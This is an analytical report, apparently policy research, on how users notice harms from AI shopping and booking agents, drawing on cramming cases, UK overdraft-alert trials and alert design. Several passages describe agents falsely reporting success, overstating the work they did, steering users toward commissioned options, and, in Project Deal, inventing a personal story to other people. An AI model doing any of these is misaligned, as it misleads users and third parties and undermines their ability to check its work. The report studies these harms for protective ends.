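Another AI system could help users notice these harms. Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in shopping advice with moderate accuracy. But it would have more trouble noticing that the advice had left out an option.

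### What each kind of harm leaves behind

The harms an agent can cause leave very different traces, and some of the traces are visible only to other people.

| Harm | Trace | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The parcel or booking | The user | On delivery, or on arrival at the hotel |
| Unwanted charge | A line on the card statement, often a confirmation email | The user and the bank | From the first charge onwards |
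| Overpayment | A correct record of the price paid | Someone who knows what the same thing cost elsewhere | Around the time of purchase, before prices change |
| Steering | The recommendation, sometimes with a label | The provider, or a tester who can compare answers with and without the sponsor | Whenever they make the comparison |
| Disclosure of personal data | The message or form the agent sent | The recipient, and a user who reads it | Before sending if the user reviews it; the consequences may come months later |
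| Omitted better option | Nothing in the result, perhaps an entry in the search log | Someone who repeats the search | While the option is still available |
| False report of success | The report, and the lack of the promised result | The user, if they check the result itself, and whoever was supposed to receive it | When something that should have happened hasn't |
| Harm to third parties | Usually in someone else's inbox, account or diary | The person harmed | Often at once, but the user may hear only if that person complains |

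Evidence of overpayment disappears quickly. A user who becomes suspicious in March about a hotel booked in January can still find the receipt, but probably not the prices other hotels were offering on the day of the booking.

When an agent discloses personal data, the user may see the consequence without connecting it to the cause. For example, an agent might tell a car dealer that its user needs a car by Friday, and the dealer might then quote a higher price. Even if the message is in the log, the higher price looks like an ordinary price. The user would have to recognise, when reading the log, that the message could raise the price.

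How long a false report of success goes unnoticed depends on what the agent was supposed to do. If an agent wrongly reports that it has cancelled a gym membership, the user can find out from the next charge. If it wrongly reports that it has appealed against a parking fine, the user may find out only after the deadline has passed. If it reports comparing twelve insurance policies when it looked at three, the user may never find out, because no noticeable problem has to follow. Programmers who test an agent's code have the same difficulty with silent failures, but they can run the program again.

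Users have little reason to look for harm to third parties, and sometimes they benefit from it. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides used Opus. Some of that gap may reflect which items were sold, but a seller who got a higher price because the buyer's agent was weaker would have had no reason to complain. The agents also said things to other people that their owners might not have approved. One explained a delay by describing a recent house move. Anthropic suspects the model made up the move because it was playing the part of a person online.

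### Whether users are still better off

A user who overpays through an agent may still do better than they would have alone. Suppose that without an agent, the hotel guest would have searched for 40 minutes and booked a room for $205. By booking a room for $190, the agent saves them $15 and $13.33 worth of time. They are $28.33 better off, which is a good reason to use the agent. But an agent that ignored commissions would have left them another $30 better off, so they also have good reason to want a different one.

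Likewise, a customer who pays €96.25 to fix a laptop worth about €540 is much better off than one who throws it away. Qiu and Mei accept that people with little time may benefit when an AI system shows them relevant products, including sponsored ones. In Project Deal, 46% of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for such an agent, and some of them had got rid of things that might otherwise have stayed in a cupboard for years. But willingness to pay is weak evidence of benefit when people can't see what they have missed.

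The benefit also depends on how well the person would have done alone. If the guest would have found the $160 room without the agent, using it costs them $30 and saves $13.33 worth of time, so they are $16.67 worse off.

Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. People who used AI spent more, and those with the steering version spent over €1 more on average. Their purchases had no better Amazon ratings. They did not notice the steering, although they trusted the AI less than others trusted ordinary search and found the task harder.

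The assistants raised spending even without a sponsor. Zac and Gal explain that Amazon's search tends to favour products that sell well, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often cost more. This result is a warning, but it doesn't settle the question for delegated agents. Amazon ratings are a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality, and the assistants only gave advice, so participants still had to do the shopping, whereas an agent that did all of it would save them more time.

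A better test would randomly assign people to shop alone, to use an agent as it is sold, or to use the same agent without its commercial arrangements. Researchers would record the full price, including all fees, and the time each person spent. They would also need to measure quality, for example by asking judges who don't know how each item was chosen to rate it, or by finding the smallest amount of cash the buyer would accept to give it up. Comparing the ordinary agent with shopping alone would show whether it helps its users. Comparing it with the modified agent would show how much users lose because of the commercial arrangements. Zac and Gal made the first comparison. Salvi and colleagues compared a persuasive assistant with a neutral one, but they did not measure how much users lost because of the persuasion.

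Individual users can't run this test on their own purchases. Suppose someone books every other trip by hand to check whether their agent pays $8 too much for similar rooms. Room prices also vary from trip to trip for other reasons, say with a standard deviation of $40. To have an 80% chance of detecting an $8 difference, they would need about 390 trips booked by hand and 390 booked by the agent, which would take around 130 years at six trips a year. A company with millions of bookings could find the difference in its records. An outside tester could send identical requests to two versions of the agent at the same moment. This would remove most of the variation, so a much smaller sample would be enough.

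## Estimating detection rates for different kinds of harm

To stop a harm, a user has to get through the four steps from the first section, so the chance of stopping it is a product:

P(stopped) = P(trace exists) × P(user looks) × P(user recognises it) × P(user acts in time)

Each probability after the first is conditional on passing all the earlier steps. The product of every term except the last is the detection rate.

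Take the delivery club that came with the water filters and costs $4 a month. Its charge always appears on the card statement, so the first term is 1. Suppose that in a given month, 25% of users read the statement closely enough to see the charge, 30% of those realise that they never wanted the club, and 70% of those cancel before the next payment. These values are only illustrative. They give

1 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0525

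so about 7.5% of users notice the charge each month and about 5% stop it. If everybody read their statement, the 5% would rise to 21%. Making cancellation effortless would raise it only to 7.5%, because so few people get as far as cancelling.

Multiplying the recognition rate from an experiment, where everyone looks, by the share of people who look in ordinary life could underestimate detection. People who look without being asked to are probably more careful than average, so they may recognise more. If they recognised the unwanted club 60% of the time instead of 30%, the monthly figure would double to 10.5%.

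### Why repetition helps less than it seems

A monthly charge gives the user a new chance to notice it every month. If every user had an independent 5.25% chance of stopping it each month, the share who had stopped it within a year would be

1 − (1 − 0.0525)¹² = 0.48

But someone who ignores the statement in January will probably ignore it in February too. Suppose the same 10% of users do all the checking, and each of them has a 52.5% chance of stopping the charge each month. In the first month, 5.25% of all users still stop the charge, but the total can never pass 10%.

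| Who checks | Stopped within 1 month | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a 5.25% chance each month | 5% | 15% | 48% | 73% |
| The same 30% of users, with a 17.5% chance each month | 5% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| The same 10% of users, with a 52.5% chance each month | 5% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Over five years, the average user would pay about $73 if everyone had the same chance of checking, and about $217 if only the same 10% of users ever checked. A short study could easily miss the difference, because after three months the totals are almost the same whether everyone checks occasionally or only 30% of users ever check.

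The evidence on cramming suggests that a small group of customers check for charges, rather than that all customers are equally likely to notice them. The survey of Inc21's customers can't settle this, because it missed people who had already cancelled. But Alsup describes how Inc21 posted each new customer a welcome letter warning that billing would start after a 15-day trial. At the peak, 100 to 200 letters a week came back as undeliverable, and about as many came back with notes such as "Please cancel this." People who opened their post could cancel at once, so those who stayed on the list were disproportionately people who didn't open theirs.

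A 10% ceiling is probably too low, though, given how many complaints Inc21 received. The 30% row may be closer, but this is a guess. More people can also start checking when something interrupts their habits, as the card replacements studied by Einav and colleagues did.

### Rough ranges for four kinds of harm

This table gives ranges for the share of harms that an ordinary user would notice within a year without special alerts. The share includes harms that the user notices too late to stop.

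| Kind of harm | Noticed within a year | Basis | What would move the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and obvious losses, such as a $900 flight to the wrong city | 80–95% | Judgement | Down if someone else handles the user's money |
| Small itemised charges, such as the $4 club | 10–50% | Measurement of cramming, with judgement to extend it to a year and to agents | Up if the user reviews all subscriptions once a year; down as unfamiliar shops fill the statement |
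| Plausible but wrong work, such as an insurance comparison that skipped most policies | 15–40% | Measurement of how often people recognise errors, judgement of how often they look | Up if the user knows the subject; down after months of good results |
| Harms with no visible comparison, such as a hotel chosen for its commission | 0–10% | Measurement in single sessions, judgement for everyday use | Up if someone shows the user what else was available |

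The range for large losses is based on the finding that people pay more attention when more money is at stake, and on the fact that a traveller booked on a flight to the wrong city will eventually find out. A parcel containing the wrong item belongs in the same row even if it was cheap, because the user will open it and see the mistake.

The estimate for plausible but wrong work starts from the coding experiment, in which people noticed about 45% of silent failures. If users at home properly check a third to nine-tenths of such work, they will notice 15% to 40% of the errors. The low end may be more realistic, because in a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible results without examining them thoroughly and realised this only in retrospect.

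Professionals miss such errors too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte prepared with AI for an Australian government department. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication, but no outside expert will check a household's insurance comparison.

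For harms where users have nothing to compare the result with, the most relevant figures come from the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 15% to 22% of people noticed bias in a persuasive assistant. But those people had read the sales pitch themselves, and a researcher then asked them about it. When an agent searches in the background, its user sees less that could raise suspicion. In Project Deal, people barely noticed that they had a weaker agent, even when they could compare results.

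A provider could narrow the ranges for small charges and wrong work with fairly little effort by checking a random sample of completed tasks for errors, then asking the affected users whether they already knew about them.

### Can a few careful users protect everyone?

Low detection rates would matter less if the people who do check protected everyone else. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) made an influential argument that they can, which became known as the informed-minority argument. In a mass market, a seller can't easily tell careful customers from careless ones or write a separate contract for each, so it has to offer everyone the terms that will win over the careful ones. Schwartz and Wilde thought lawmakers should ask whether enough consumers compared offers to make sellers compete, rather than whether the typical consumer knew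 enough to choose well, as lawmakers tended to ask at the time.

One of their examples is a shop with 50 good widgets and 50 poor ones that look the same to most people. Fifty expert customers buy only good widgets. Another 50 customers choose at random, so 25 of them also pick good ones, and the shop needs 75 good widgets. If it stocks 75 good widgets and 25 poor ones, the random buyers pick good ones more often, and the shop needs about 88. It keeps running short until it sells only good widgets, or stops serving the experts and sells only poor ones at a lower price.

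The argument depends on how many customers are careful. Schwartz and Wilde mention a senator who thought 10% was enough to police the market for loans, and a national commission that put the figure at between a third and a half. Neither justified the figure. The share needed depends on how much a seller can gain from careless customers. Suppose a seller makes $20 from each customer and could make another $1 by adding a harsh term, but would lose every customer who reads the contract. Adding the term raises the seller's profit if fewer than one customer in 21, or about 5%, reads it.

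*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. If two customers in 1,000 read the contract, the seller in the example would profit from any harsh term worth more than about 4 cents per customer.

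In a 2009 version of the study, the researchers made a similar calculation for a real term, a promise of maintenance and support. They estimated that a seller would be better off losing every informed buyer than offering this term, and that this would probably still be true if ten times as many buyers, or even more, were informed.

This doesn't prove that the contracts were unfair, since a company may treat customers well to protect its reputation. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so some who ignored a well-known company's licence may have sensibly relied on its reputation. Careful shoppers may do more to keep prices down than to improve contract terms, because prices are much easier to compare. They don't always help other shoppers, though, as the parking example showed.

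The informed-minority argument is weaker still for delegated agents. Schwartz and Wilde limited it to mass transactions, because careful customers stop protecting careless ones once a seller can treat the two groups differently. Their example was new-car sales, where the salesperson gets to know the buyer and bargains over the price. They doubted that unequal treatment was a serious problem even there. In one study they cite, dealers quoted a poorly dressed Black man an average of $82 more than a well-dressed one, or about 2%.

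Agents could make many ordinary purchases more like buying a car, with terms negotiated separately for each buyer. Two people with the same agent give it different instructions, budgets and permissions. If one of them spots a bad hotel booking and gets it changed, the other's booking stays as it was.

A provider can also see which users open the log and dispute charges, information that sellers in 1979 could rarely get. It might treat those users better without intending to. For example, if it trained its agent to reduce complaints, the agent could learn to take more care with people who complain.

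Some faults affect every user in the same way. For example, a model that misreads a certain kind of ticked box may do so for everyone. One careful user who reports the problem could then protect the rest, but only if the report reaches someone who can fix the model.

### When reports reveal a pattern

A detection rate too low to protect most individuals can still reveal a widespread problem. Suppose the delivery club signs up 100,000 people who didn't want it, 5% of them notice, and a tenth of those report it. The 95,000 people who didn't notice are still paying, but the 500 resulting complaints are plenty for an investigator to act on, provided one body collects them.

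Real frauds often produce fewer than 500 reports per 100,000 victims. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compared complaints with customer records in nine cases brought by US authorities. In the five cases where victims lost roughly $30 to $110 on average, the rate was 0.35 to 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. That is 35 to 730 per 100,000, so 500 is towards the optimistic end. In the four cases with average losses of about $500 or more, the rate was 28 to 144 per 1,000. These rates may be too high for a typical fraud, because the paper included only cases with at least 150 complaints.

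Victims also complain to different organisations. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three US government surveys of people who knew they had been defrauded. About 30% had complained to the seller or manufacturer and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Only 4.8% had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If the 5,000 people who noticed the delivery club behaved the same way, about 1,500 would complain to the club, which would have little reason to share that evidence, and about 240 would complain to an agency or Better Business Bureau.

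The Inc21 case shows how a company can keep operating when nobody puts the reports about it together. Verizon suspended billing for one of Inc21's products in July 2005 because of unauthorised charges. AT&T warned Inc21 in March 2007, and another telephone company, Qwest, cut off a different product in June 2008. Each had seen enough to act, but Inc21 carried on elsewhere. Its owner left the Verizon suspension out of a later application and named his mother as the company's president.

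Other sellers did this on a larger scale. The Senate Commerce Committee found "hub companies" that controlled many small sellers and could move new charges to another name when complaints rose. One of them, daData, shared owners with at least eight sellers and provided services to about 40 more. If 500 reports were spread evenly across 48 names and five telephone companies, each company would see about two reports per name.

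Rare harms may not stand out even if one body collects every report. At the rate in the delivery-club example, a fault that harms 200 people produces one report. At the lowest rate Raval found, it would take about 86,000 victims to produce 30 reports.

Personalised harms are also difficult to detect, because users' complaints about them can be hard to connect. An agent might overpay for one user's hotel, buy another the wrong insurance and give a third user's address to a stranger. Even if all three complained, their reports would have no seller, product or amount in common. An investigator would have to group them by agent and software version, and few users know which version they have.

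Some groups of victims are also less likely to report a harm. Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents in an area rises from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The gap also appeared in cases where victims had lost thousands of dollars and had good reason to find out how to complain, so Raval thinks lower social trust is a more likely explanation than lack of information. An investigator who only counts reports will therefore be slower to find a harm concentrated in these communities. Raval suggests giving complaints from such areas more weight.

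Finding the pattern does not by itself get anyone's money back. Inc21 sued some of its own call centres for inventing tens of thousands of sales, but it refunded customers those centres had signed up only if they complained and asked for a refund. A court ordered nearly $38 million in restitution only after the FTC sued.

Collecting reports can't reveal a harm that leaves no trace, however many people it affects.

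## Which alerts and disclosures help

British regulators spent about a decade trying to get bank customers to notice their overdraft charges. Researchers measured the effect of each attempt and found that only automatic enrolment in text alerts made much difference to what customers paid overall. After a 2008 inquiry, the large banks agreed to send customers an annual summary of what their account had cost. From 2012, they offered free text alerts to anyone who signed up. By early 2018, they had to enrol customers automatically, sending some of these alerts to everyone who didn't decline them.

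### A summary once a year

Hunt, Kelly and Garavito (2015), in *Message received?*, followed 500,000 customers of one bank for 30 months while it was sending out the annual summaries, which listed the past year's overdraft charges and interest. The bank sent each summary on the anniversary of the account's opening, so the researchers could compare people who had received their first one with people who were still months away from theirs. The summaries had no detectable effect on overdraft charges, on how much money people kept in their accounts or on how many moved to another bank. The estimated change in charges for unarranged overdrafts, which customers had not agreed with the bank beforehand, was 1p, on an average of £2.47 a month.

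The summaries did lead a few more people to change account type at the same bank. About 7% of customers did this in a normal year, and the first summary raised the rate by about one percentage point. The effect was largest among people with packaged accounts, which come with extras such as insurance, and it disappeared after about four months. The second summary had no such effect. An annual summary can still be useful to someone deciding whether to change account type, but it comes too late to help them avoid the overdraft charges it reports. Hunt and colleagues thought the summaries failed because they came rarely, at no particularly useful moment, and suggested no clear action.

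Despite these results, 63% of customers who remembered getting a summary said in an official survey that it had helped them understand their account's costs and benefits at least somewhat. Asking people whether a disclosure is helpful is therefore a poor way to find out whether it changes what they do.

In *Sending out an SMS*, Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018) found that only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for the optional texts. Hunt and colleagues estimated that signing up cut unarranged overdraft charges by 6%, and that using the bank's mobile app cut them by 8%. Customers who did both paid 24% less, more than the two effects combined, perhaps because a warning is more useful to someone who can move money within a minute of reading it. But people often signed up just after an expensive overdraft, when they may also have been making other changes, so these estimates are less certain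 than those from a randomised trial.

### The overdraft-alert trials

In 2017, people in the UK paid an estimated £2.6 billion in charges for overdrafts and unpaid items (payments that a bank refuses because the account is short of money). Researchers worked with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, and two of the country's six largest banks to test whether automatic texts would reduce these charges, in trials covering 1.1 million customers. *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results, which appeared in full in the *Journal of Finance*.

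The banks enrolled randomly chosen customers in different combinations of alerts. The most successful were just-in-time alerts, which arrive when customers are about to be charged but can still avoid it. The banks already had a grace period, so a customer who went overdrawn in the morning paid nothing if they put the money back before a cut-off later that day. A typical text told customers they were using their unarranged overdraft and should "transfer funds before cut-off to avoid charges."

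These texts cut charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4% to 8%. Nationwide, this would save customers £170 million to £240 million a year, or roughly 7% to 9% of what they were paying.

Fewer than 10% of customers opted out, even at the bank where they could do so by replying to a text. The bank emailed a separate group to encourage them to sign up for a low-balance alert, and about 9% did.

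Every two just-in-time alerts led to about one extra login. Roughly a quarter of alerts prompted a transfer into the account, averaging £465, while spending fell by only about £4 per alert, so most people who acted were using money they already had. According to the FCA, customers who got a morning alert cleared 2.4 times as many overdrafts in the next five hours as customers who didn't. *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same trials, found that the alerts for unarranged overdrafts barely changed how many transfers customers made each month. Many people may have made the same transfers sooner.

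The banks also sent early warnings when a balance fell below £50 or £100. Adding these to the just-in-time texts produced no statistically significant further saving, although Grubb and colleagues could not rule out a worthwhile one. The warnings often came only a day or two before the overdraft, and many were false alarms. Before the trials, Adams and colleagues had used past records from two banks to estimate how a £100 warning would perform. Among customers without an arranged overdraft, it would have come before 81% to 88% of overdrafts, but an overdraft would have followed only 12% to 14% of the warnings. Just-in-time alerts avoid these false alarms because the bank sends them only once the account is overdrawn or a payment is about to fail.

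### Why the first estimate was higher

Before the trials, Caflisch and colleagues estimated that automatic texts cut unpaid-item charges by 21% to 24% and unarranged overdraft charges by 25%. The estimates came from two banks that enrolled customers in stages, not from a randomised experiment. The researchers compared customers before and after enrolment with customers who had not yet been enrolled.

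The difference may be due more to which customers were studied than to the lack of randomisation. *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* (2018), a set of slides by the researchers, reports that among customers who also had an arranged overdraft, the texts saved an average of 35p a month in the staged roll-out and 36p in the randomised trial. These customers had been paying average charges of £1.30 a month in the roll-out and £2.38 in the trial, so the savings were 27% and 15% respectively. Average charges were probably higher in the trial because it left out people who were unlikely to pay them, such as those whose balance never fell below £1,000.

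This doesn't explain everything. Among customers without an arranged overdraft, the slides show a reduction of about 18% from both methods. Adams and colleagues also suggest that the banks and the timing may have made a difference. The lower estimates better reflect how texts affect people at risk of being charged.

### Why the texts worked, and why most charges remained

Much of the saving depended on sending the texts to everyone. If only 8% of customers get texts that cut their charges by 18%, and their charges were average to begin with, total charges fall by about 1.4%.

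The timing also mattered because the text came a few hours before a deadline, when customers could still avoid the charge by acting at once. Without the grace period, the text would have come too late for them to avoid it.

It was also short and concerned a single fact about the customer's own account. In another experiment, described in *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope with Limited Attention*, Ben-David, Mintz and Sade tested overdraft reminders on users of a personal finance platform in the United States and Canada. Reminders sent when they were needed reduced overdrafts, and simpler ones worked better. Hebrew University's *Navigating Financial Uncertainty* (2025) adds that the experiment covered more than 39,000 people and the most effective messages emphasised avoiding a loss.

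The British trials did not test these features one at a time. No group got a text without a grace period, for example, so we can't say how much of the effect came from the warning and how much from the chance to act on it.

Even with these advantages, the texts did not prevent most of the charges. The FCA estimated that customers could have avoided more than half of their days in overdraft in 2016 by using their savings or a credit card. The just-in-time texts reduced days in unarranged overdraft by 15% to 21% and in arranged overdraft by 4% to 9%.

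One reason may be that customers didn't know what an overdraft cost. When Adams and colleagues surveyed people in the trials, no more than 11% in any group could say what a day in an unarranged overdraft would cost. The texts generally didn't include this cost. Not knowing it may also be why only 2% to 7% of those who acted on an alert used a credit card, although that was usually a cheaper way to borrow.

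Alerts also cut charges by a larger percentage for people who rarely paid them. Caflisch and colleagues found that these people could avoid as much as half of their charges, while the heaviest users still paid most of theirs. In the randomised trial, among customers without an arranged overdraft, the texts cut charges by 28% for people who had paid none in the previous six months and by 9% for the heaviest users. The heaviest users still saved more money, because they had been paying about £19 a month. At one bank, alerts about arranged overdrafts had no detectable effect on the heaviest users, who went on paying more than £27 a month.

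An alert seems most useful to someone who normally keeps track of their balance but has lost track of it. It seems less useful to someone who overdraws every month because their wages don't last, since they probably already know their balance is low.

### A better display of the agent's steps

A provider could also try to make an agent's record easier to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, found that people missed errors in an ordinary log and then designed several new displays.

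In a first test, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. These figures are rough because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

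The researchers then built the checklist into a full display that linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Another 12 people, all employees of a large technology company, each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
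| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. It helped them catch errors faster but made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, and the changes in time and confidence are uncertain too.

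The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklists by hand from the agent's own log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Checklists generated automatically from the log would have the same problem.

The list of assumptions seems worth keeping, because some participants used it to find errors. One said that the agent had chosen the most common breed in a task about a dog, and that finding this in the ordinary display would have taken a lot of reading. But the agent that bought the water filters would probably not have listed the delivery club, because it hadn't detected that it had joined one.

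### Three messages an agent could send

The overdraft texts suggest a different approach, which is to send the user a short message about one event while there is still time to change it.

| Event | Message | If the user doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| A new recurring charge | "Your water filter order included a free trial of a delivery club. From tomorrow it will cost $4 a month. Reply STOP to cancel." | The club starts charging |
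| A price above the user's usual range | "Your hotel room in Chicago costs $190 a night. You usually pay $130 to $165. You can cancel free until 6 pm. Reply OTHERS to see cheaper rooms." | The booking stands |
| An irreversible action | "Your tax return is ready to go to j.park@example.com, who is not in your contacts. You can't undo this. Reply SEND to allow it." | The email stays unsent |

Each message states the cost or consequence, which the overdraft texts mostly left out. Users can act by replying, so they don't have to find the seller's cancellation page. The messages describe results instead of clicks because people object more when they understand what is at stake. For example, users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its single actions.

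A log of every step would contain most of the same information. But the log for the water filters might have 60 entries, and the important one might read "Delivery options: kept default selection." To catch the problem, the user would have to open the log, read as far as that entry and suspect that it meant a subscription. The log is still useful when someone knows that something went wrong and wants to find out how.

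The day before the first payment is a reasonable time to send the message about the club subscription, provided that replying to it cancels the subscription. At the time of the order, the user still has two weeks to cancel and little reason to do so right away. A message sent the day after the payment would come too late to save the first $4.

The hotel message is the weakest of the three. It would flag an unusually high price but not a commission that adds a few dollars to every booking. If the agent always overpaid slightly, its own purchases would gradually raise the "usual" range. The cheaper rooms it lists would also come from the same search that favoured hotels paying a commission. Labelling the room "Sponsored" wouldn't solve this, since such labels did little in the ebook experiment.

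The email message is an approval prompt, because nothing happens until the user answers. It will work only if the user gets few like it.

### How many alerts to send

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week and its alert system wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The user gets about 10 needless alerts a week, or more than 500 a year. If two of the 200 actions are harmful and the system flags 80% of those, the user also gets 1.6 useful alerts a week on average. About one alert in seven is useful, which is close to the accuracy of the low-balance warnings for bank customers without an arranged overdraft.

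As an agent becomes more reliable, a smaller share of alerts are useful. If it takes one harmful action every five weeks instead of two every week, only about one alert in 63 is useful.

It makes more sense to start with the number of alerts a user is likely to read and adjust the system to send about that many. A system that flags fewer actions sends fewer needless alerts but misses more harmful actions. The table shows how this might work with 200 actions a week, two of them harmful. The shares of actions flagged are illustrative.

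| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Needless alerts a week | Useful alerts a week | Share of alerts that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 9.9 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 38% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

The strictest system could prevent the most harm even though it misses half of the harmful actions. Suppose people act on 60% of the useful alerts from the strictest system, which sends two alerts a week, but on only 25% of those from the loosest, which sends eleven or twelve. The strictest system then stops 0.6 harmful actions a week, and the loosest stops 0.4. To match the strictest system, the loosest would need people to act on at least 38% of its useful alerts. Providers could measure the real response rates with randomised trials like the banks'.

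Alerts for some kinds of harm can have a low rate of false alarms. The automated check in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would mean fewer than one needless alert a week here. But it looks for dangerous actions, which are probably easier to define than purchases the user didn't want.

Alerts should also cover the largest avoidable losses first. A 10% chance that the user doesn't want a $4-a-month subscription is an expected loss of $4.80 over a year. A 2% chance that a nonrefundable $900 flight is on the wrong date is an expected loss of $18. If the user can get only one alert that day, it should be about the flight, even though the agent is much more likely to be wrong about the subscription.

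Only 2% to 5% of the bank customers surveyed said the texts came too often, and 84% to 92% found them helpful. But most people in the trials probably got few texts, since in one group 81% of customers had paid no overdraft charges in the previous six months. The trials also lasted only five months, and the comparison for unarranged overdraft texts ended after about two, when the banks had to enrol everybody. The trials therefore can't show whether people would still read such messages after years of getting several a week. In the Turkish overdraft experiment, attention faded quickly.

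### Sellers may raise other prices

If alerts help customers avoid a charge, the seller earns less from it and may raise another price to compensate. In *Cellular Service Demand* (2015), Grubb and Osborne studied an agreement that required American mobile-phone companies to alert customers who exceeded their allowance. Their model predicted that the companies would respond by raising monthly fees, leaving the average customer $33 a year worse off.

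The earlier hotel example shows how this can happen. If alerts cut the share of guests who miss the parking fee from 50% to 25%, the room's advertised price rises from $90 to $95. Guests who start noticing the fee are $10 better off, after accounting for the effort of parking elsewhere, and everyone else is $5 worse off. Out of 100 guests, 25 gain a total of $250 and 75 lose a total of $375.

The $125 net loss is the effort newly alerted guests put into parking down the road. Moving money between bank accounts takes much less effort, so overdraft alerts would cause a much smaller loss of this kind. The alerts could still raise costs for customers who were already careful and for those who miss the charge anyway.

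The British trials can't show whether banks raised other prices after the alerts became compulsory. In Boston College's *Banking on a timely warning*, Grubb is optimistic that they won't, because American banks didn't raise prices to make up for lost revenue after a 2009 law reduced hidden credit card charges. The comparison is imperfect, since that law restricted the charges themselves. Competition probably matters as well, because a seller can absorb some of the lost revenue if it was making a healthy profit from the hidden charge, but not if it was using the charge to fund a discount.

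If alerts reduced an agent provider's commissions, the provider might likewise raise its subscription price, in the earlier example from $15 a month towards the $20 it costs to run the agent. Some users would pay more, but they would see the price before signing up, and the provider would have less reason to choose expensive hotels.

### Who writes the alerts

An agent that writes its own alerts may leave out the one that matters, just as its summary may leave out a mistake it didn't detect. Its provider may also prefer not to send some alerts, such as one about a hotel that paid the provider a commission.

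Banks had a similar conflict of interest, because they earned money from the charges that the texts helped people avoid. One of the researchers found that, when alerts were optional, customers at two large banks had to find an obscure online setting to sign up. In May 2025, Santander stopped sending five kinds of text that the rules didn't require, including low-balance warnings.

The compulsory texts worked despite this conflict because the banks had little discretion over them. Regulators decided which events required an alert, and a computer can detect an overdraft without judging whether the customer would want to know. Alerts about agents could use equally simple rules, such as sending a message whenever a seller sets up a recurring payment or an attachment is about to go to a new address.

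It would also help if the alert came from a company that doesn't rely on the agent's account of events. A bank can see a payment to a new company, although it may not learn about a free trial until the first charge. An email service can see the recipient and the attachment before sending a message. Either could alert the user directly, preferably through a channel where the agent can't read or remove the alert.

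This approach works only for events that leave a record outside the agent, so a bank or email service could not warn a guest that the agent chose a hotel because it paid a commission.

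## Protections that do not depend on the user noticing

Customers who spot a payment they never agreed to can usually dispute it and get their money back. But in the United States, the time limits for disputing a payment start when the bank sends the statement, so people who don't read their statements are less protected.

### Deadlines that start with the statement

Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, someone whose debit card is lost or stolen can lose at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they take longer. They also have 60 days from when the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorised payment to report it. If they miss that deadline, their liability for payments made after it is unlimited, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

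Suppose a fraudster charges a debit card $15 on the 15th of every month, starting in January, and the bank sends the first statement on 31 January. The 60 days end on 1 April. A customer who notices at the end of December still has protection for the first three charges but may lose the $135 from the other nine if an earlier report would have stopped them.

A notice of a credit card billing error must reach the card company within 60 days of the first statement that shows it, but many cramming victims took months or years to find a charge. A separate rule limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

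British law allows longer. The Payment Services Regulations 2017, which follow an EU directive, give customers up to 13 months from the date of an unauthorised payment to report it, though they must do so without undue delay once they know. That is long enough for someone who checks their account once a year, but not for someone who never checks it.

### Permission for the agent but not for the purchase

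These protections mostly cover payments that the customer did not authorise. Under the US debit card rules, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to an agent that has the user's card details. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, concluded after a symposium on the subject that it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents.

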